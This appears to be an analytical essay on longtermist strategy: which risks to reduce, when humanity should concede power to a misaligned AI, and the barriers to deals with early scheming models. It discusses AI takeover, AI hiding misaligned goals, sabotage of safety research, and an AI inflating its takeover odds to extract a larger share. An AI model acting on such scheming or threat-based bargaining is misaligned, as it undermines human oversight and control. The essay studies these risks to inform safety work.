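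For people who are unsure whether value has a ceiling, the average value of a future across views depends on how the views are compared. Forethought gives an example in which common-sense utopia is worth 80% of the best feasible future on two views with a ceiling and 0.01% on a view without one. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 53%. This assumes that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on every view, which Forethought finds implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this assumption, the discovery would have cut the weight of the view without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it was, even though it meant that far more value was at stake on that view. Under the comparisons that Forethought prefers, the view without a ceiling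 counts for more, and the average for a future confined to a few stars is much lower than 53%.

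## Which risks to reduce first, and when to concede a share

If value is proportional to power and shares of power stay fixed, a 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity's power is as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it. Either risk lowers the expected value of the future by 1% of what it would be worth if humanity kept all its power. Someone who could remove only one of these risks should choose whichever takes fewer resources to remove.

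The ranking changes if either condition fails. The table below shows the expected loss from each risk in four cases. "May grow" means that a loss of a tenth has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a total loss, and "saturates" means that a share $x$ is worth $1-e^{-10x}$.

| | 10% chance of losing a tenth | 1% chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Value is linear, shares stay fixed | 0.010 | 0.010 |
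| Value is linear, the loss may grow | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Value saturates, shares stay fixed | 0.000008 | 0.010 |
| Value saturates, the loss may grow | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If value saturates and shares stay fixed, a 1% risk of total loss is about 1,300 times as important as a 10% risk of losing a tenth. But if the smaller loss has a 10% chance of becoming total, the two risks are equally important again, because both are a 1% chance of losing everything. So people who disagree about whether value has a ceiling can still agree that it's important to stop partial losses from growing.

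How the other side uses its share matters less. If an AI does as much harm with each unit of power as humanity does good, the damage from losing a tenth of power doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the damage from losing all of it also doubles, from 1 to 2, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if the total loss would take a different form. For example, a 10% chance of losing a tenth to this AI is twice as bad as a 1% chance of painless extinction.

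### Separating survival from quality

MacAskill and Assadi give a formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* for comparing actions that reduce the chance of catastrophe with actions that improve the future in other ways. Let $P_x$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action $x$, and let $K_x$ be the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. The baseline $b$ is what happens if they waste the time or money instead. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action improves expected value by

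$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact.

In their example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. The existential impact is $(1-0.99)\times 1 = +0.01$ and the trajectory impact is $1\times(0.95-1) = -0.05$. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it.

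The verdict depends on the risk lasting only a century. Suppose the 1% risk came back every century and only a world government could remove it. Without one, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries, and its chances would keep falling after that. If most of the value lies further in the future, a guaranteed 95% of it would be better than accepting the recurring risk.

The formula also shows why the threshold for "existential" matters less than it might seem. Suppose an action would eliminate a 10% chance of permanently losing 60% of the future's value. With a 90% threshold, this loss isn't an existential catastrophe, and the action has a trajectory impact of 0.06. With a 50% threshold, the loss is an existential catastrophe, and the formula gives an existential impact of 0.10. The real benefit is still 0.06, and the formula overstates it by counting the surviving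 40% of the value as zero.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people work on "grand challenges" and not only on existential risks. A grand challenge is an event whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives. On the proportional view, a decision that changes the chance of losing a tenth of humanity's power by one percentage point just meets this threshold, and the world government decision is about forty times the threshold.

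The 0.1% threshold measures how much is at stake, not how easily a particular person could influence the decision, so it helps people decide what to consider but not what to do first.

### What each view recommends

On the proportional view, the priority is to stop small losses from growing. Xu argues in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* that safety research should make aligned AI about as competitive as unaligned AI. He compares this to climate change, where policy is meant to stop people from polluting and technical research is meant to make it cheap not to. If using AI well is about as profitable as using it badly, most people will use it well, and the few who don't won't be able to outgrow everyone else. Xu thinks a loss that stays at 10% is bad but tolerable.

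This gives safety researchers a demanding target, because an AI system that never disobeys but makes its owner's resources grow half as fast as a rival's would still leave humanity with a shrinking share. This is also why Xu wants people to understand AI strategies well enough to copy them.

People who accept the all-or-nothing view would try to prevent a partial loss only if it made a nearly worthless future more likely. They would have little reason to care how a surviving civilisation divides the galaxies.

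On the graded view, that division matters in itself. MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying some irreversible decisions, for example through a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space or treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. They also want to prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI. Even short-lived shifts of power could matter. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use them to stay in power for twenty more, and advanced AI might arrive in that time and make the regime permanent.

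All three views give high priority to stopping an unaligned AI from taking everything, but they can imply different ways of doing so. Suppose that putting all advanced AI under one government would lower the risk of takeover from 10% to 7%, but would make every surviving future 5% less valuable. The existential impact is +0.03 and the trajectory impact is about −0.047. Someone with the graded view should oppose the plan, while someone with the all-or-nothing view should support it. Someone with the proportional view, which counts only humanity's share of power, should support it too, since the government is human. That seems like a weakness in the proportional view, because it ignores which humans hold the power.

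### When giving up a share is worthwhile

Humanity might also give up some power on purpose. Suppose the risk of losing everything is $p$, and humanity could lower it to $q$ by permanently conceding a fraction $f$ of its power, perhaps to an AI that would otherwise try to take over. If value is proportional to power and the conceded share is worth nothing, the concession pays when

$$(1-f)(1-q) > 1-p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < \frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

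| Risk of total loss without the concession | Risk with it | Most that humanity should concede |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | 56% |

Conceding half makes sense only if the risk of losing everything is more than 50% to begin with.

The risk $q$ has to include any danger the concession itself creates. An AI with a fifth of the world's resources may be much better able to seize the rest, so a deal that removes one reason to rebel could still leave $q$ nearly as high as $p$.

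The limit also depends on how much the remaining share is worth. If value saturates as in the first table, reducing the risk from 30% to 10% would justify conceding about 85%, because the remaining 15% would still be worth about 78% of the maximum. If total loss means painless extinction, and the AI would do as much harm with its share as humanity would have done good with it, the limit falls from 22% to 11%.

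### What an AI would accept

A settlement also has to be good enough for the AI to accept. Suppose the whole 30% risk comes from a single AI that cares only about its expected resources and would keep any agreement. Without a deal it expects 30% of the universe, so it will refuse anything less, and humanity should refuse to give more. Neither side can gain from an agreement, because any expected gain for one is a loss for the other.

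That changes if fighting is destructive. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, the AI can expect only 27% from fighting and humanity only 63%. The AI should then accept anything over 27%, and humanity should be willing to concede up to 37%. This is the basic reason to expect rational enemies to negotiate.

The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational enemies might fight rather than make a deal. Each side may hide information about its strength, the prize may be hard to divide, or the sides may be unable to make promises that the other believes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies these reasons to AI in *Making deals with early schemers* and thinks the main problem is making credible promises.

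Even a successful settlement of this kind would cost humanity more than a quarter of the future. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest a way to make the price much lower. They want developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system would prefer a safe small payment to a risky attempt at taking everything. For example, its utility from $w$ dollars of wealth might be

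$$u(w) = 1-e^{-0.01w}.$$

To this AI, $394 is worth about 0.98, and the whole universe is worth at most 1. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and humans have a 51% chance of paying what they promised. Rebelling is worth at most 0.50, and a 51% chance of $394 is worth slightly more, so it cooperates. As a wage, $394 is about 10 cents a day. An AI one ten-thousandth as risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which is probably still much less than a superintelligent AI's work would be worth.

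The scheme fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to get paid. If it expects a 60% chance of winning and a 51% chance of payment, no offer is large enough, because even an infinite payment would be worth only 0.51. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful systems may be in this position, and hope to make deals with weaker ones first. It's unclear whether training on small bets would affect how an AI thinks about taking over the world. In early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

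Human rivals could benefit from the same kind of deal. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the US and China each have a 50% chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and a 50% chance of ending up with 1. If each cares about the logarithm of its resources, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000. The deal wouldn't change humanity's total share, but on the graded view it could make the future much better by preventing one country from controlling everything. They would have to agree early, because a country that knows it's about to win has no reason to share.

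### Deals with AIs that are too weak to take over

Timing also matters for deals with AI systems, because a system with little chance of taking over should accept a much smaller share. Redwood Research is mainly interested in misaligned systems with at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system expects more capable successors to replace it, and those successors probably won't share its goals. It might agree to reveal its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, humans would donate money to a foundation that represented its interests, with most of the money held in escrow until people could check that the system had kept the deal.

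The concession formula shows how much room there could be for a bargain. Suppose the early system's help would lower the risk of a takeover by later systems from 30% to 25%. Humanity should then be willing to concede up to 6.7% of the future. If the early system would otherwise expect to get 1%, it should accept as little as about 1.3%, which allows for the remaining 25% chance that a later AI takes everything. Any share between 1.3% and 6.7% would benefit both sides at the later AI's expense.

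Distrust could leave no room for a deal. If the early system thinks there's only a one-in-five chance that humans will hand over the promised share, it will want 6.7%, which is the most humanity would concede.

Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, is less than 80% sure that there will be a large and clearly recognisable range of deals that both sides would accept. One problem is that nobody has the authority to offer a percentage of the future. An AI company can't commit resources that belong to everyone else, and future people can't negotiate. AI may also improve so quickly that there is hardly any time between the point where a developer can get what it wants without offering anything in return and the point where no credible offer would satisfy the AI.

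There is a little evidence about how current models respond to offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They gave it the chance to object openly to tasks instead of misleading the experimenters, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money made no more difference than letting Claude take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment suggests that giving a model another option can change what it does, but it doesn't show that payment works.

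Threats could have the opposite effect. *Against Coercion* (2026) asks readers to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers will destroy it unless it adopts their values. The paper predicts that a human would react with anger and mistrust instead of sincerely adopting those values. An AI may not have those feelings, but if its goals differed from its designers', it would have an obvious reason to hide them.

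### Whether either side would keep its word

An AI has good reasons to doubt human promises. People control much of what it sees, and researchers often put models in fictional situations to test whether they misbehave. An offer of payment for admitting to misalignment could easily be another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that companies adopt rules to help models recognise honest offers. Broader rules would prohibit more deceptive tests, including some that help developers find misalignment.

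Even if an AI believes the offer, that may not be enough, because it can't legally own property. People could give it a bank account and later take the money back. Promises about the distant future are even less secure. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* points out that AI companies can't come close to guaranteeing how past models will be treated, and worries that making such promises would damage trust. Pan therefore suggests prioritizing quick, irreversible payments for things people can check immediately, such as evidence of misalignment. This is sensible, but it rules out the most valuable thing an AI could sell, a promise never to take over.

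Such a promise is also hard to keep. An AI that accepts 5% of the future when it has a 5% chance of taking over may want to renegotiate once its chance reaches 50%. People could limit a deal to, say, twenty years, but both sides might then race to strengthen their positions before it expires. The Forethought essay on early agreements also suggests capping how much anyone can sign away, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap limits the damage from a foolish deal, but it excludes some concessions that the formula would justify.

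Property rights might make AI systems more reliable partners. *How to Count AIs* argues that corporations run by AI would have assets for courts to confiscate, and that those that profited from trade would have a reason to stop rogue AIs from disrupting it. The paper acknowledges the worry that an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to turn on people. The threat of confiscation deters an AI only while courts are able to enforce it.

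### A superintelligence that doesn't take everything

A superintelligent AI might leave humans something even without an agreement. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, which the AI can buy or steal. Thompson starts with humans who can punish theft, then gradually weakens their position.

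If humans lose less by punishing the AI than by letting it steal, their threat to punish it is credible, and the AI buys zinc instead of stealing it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to a rival's territory. A patient AI will then take only some of their zinc, so that they stay and produce more.

If people can't leave either, the AI becomes something like a self-interested king. Let $S$ be what it gets in the first year by stealing everything, $s$ what it gets in each later year once people have little reason to produce, and $T$ what it gets each year from a moderate tax. If it values next year's zinc at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, it prefers the tax when

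$$\delta(S-s) \geq S-T.$$

With $S=100$, $s=10$ and $T=40$, the AI will tax people if its discount factor $\delta$ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough.

Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there's almost nothing to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays in advance for zinc that people haven't produced yet. Otherwise it ignores them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

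The model depends heavily on the AI wanting what humans produce. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the idea that a superintelligence might have better things to do than make zinc. But people also use land and energy, and the AI might be able to replace them with machines. Suppose that in the example above, the AI could steal everything and then use machines to produce 50 units a year on the same land. This is more than the 40 it would get from taxing people, so it should steal everything however patient it is. The case with payment in advance has another weakness, because the game ends once the humans deliver the zinc, and the AI never gets the option of forcing people to work.

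People can also avoid complete theft without keeping any share of power. Thompson accepts that his patient ruler could be a slave-owner who keeps people healthy because healthy people produce more. They might be much better off than if the AI had killed them, but they would have no say over the long-run future, which counts as a total loss under the definition used here.

### Rewarding threats

Conceding a share of power to an AI so that it won't rebel gives it a reason to become more dangerous. If humans always offer a share slightly larger than the AI's chance of taking over, an AI that raises its chance from 5% to 15% before negotiating can triple its share. It can do this even if it doesn't want a war, because it only has to make one look more winnable. The danger is similar to that of a small group threatening to destroy the world, except that this AI could gain from carrying out its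 threat.

Payments for good behaviour can have the same problem. Transformer describes a hypothetical company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed in the past. The offer could give a model a reason to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later.

Refusing concessions to any AI that became dangerous in order to get them removes the reason to try, as long as AI systems know about this policy and believe it. But refusing doesn't help against an AI that would attempt a takeover anyway, and people may not be able to tell which kind they are facing. Being able to make firm commitments doesn't fully solve this. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that both sides could commit themselves to incompatible demands.

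Rewarding an AI for help against later systems is safer than rewarding it according to the size of the threat it poses, because it can then gain more by being useful than by being frightening. Humanity also needs to consider whether one concession will lead to others. Suppose it concedes 22% of its remaining power each time this would cut the risk of total loss from 30% to 10%, and the risk keeps returning to 30%. Each concession slightly increases the power humanity can expect to keep, but after five of them it has less than 29% of the power it started with, even if it has avoided total loss every time.
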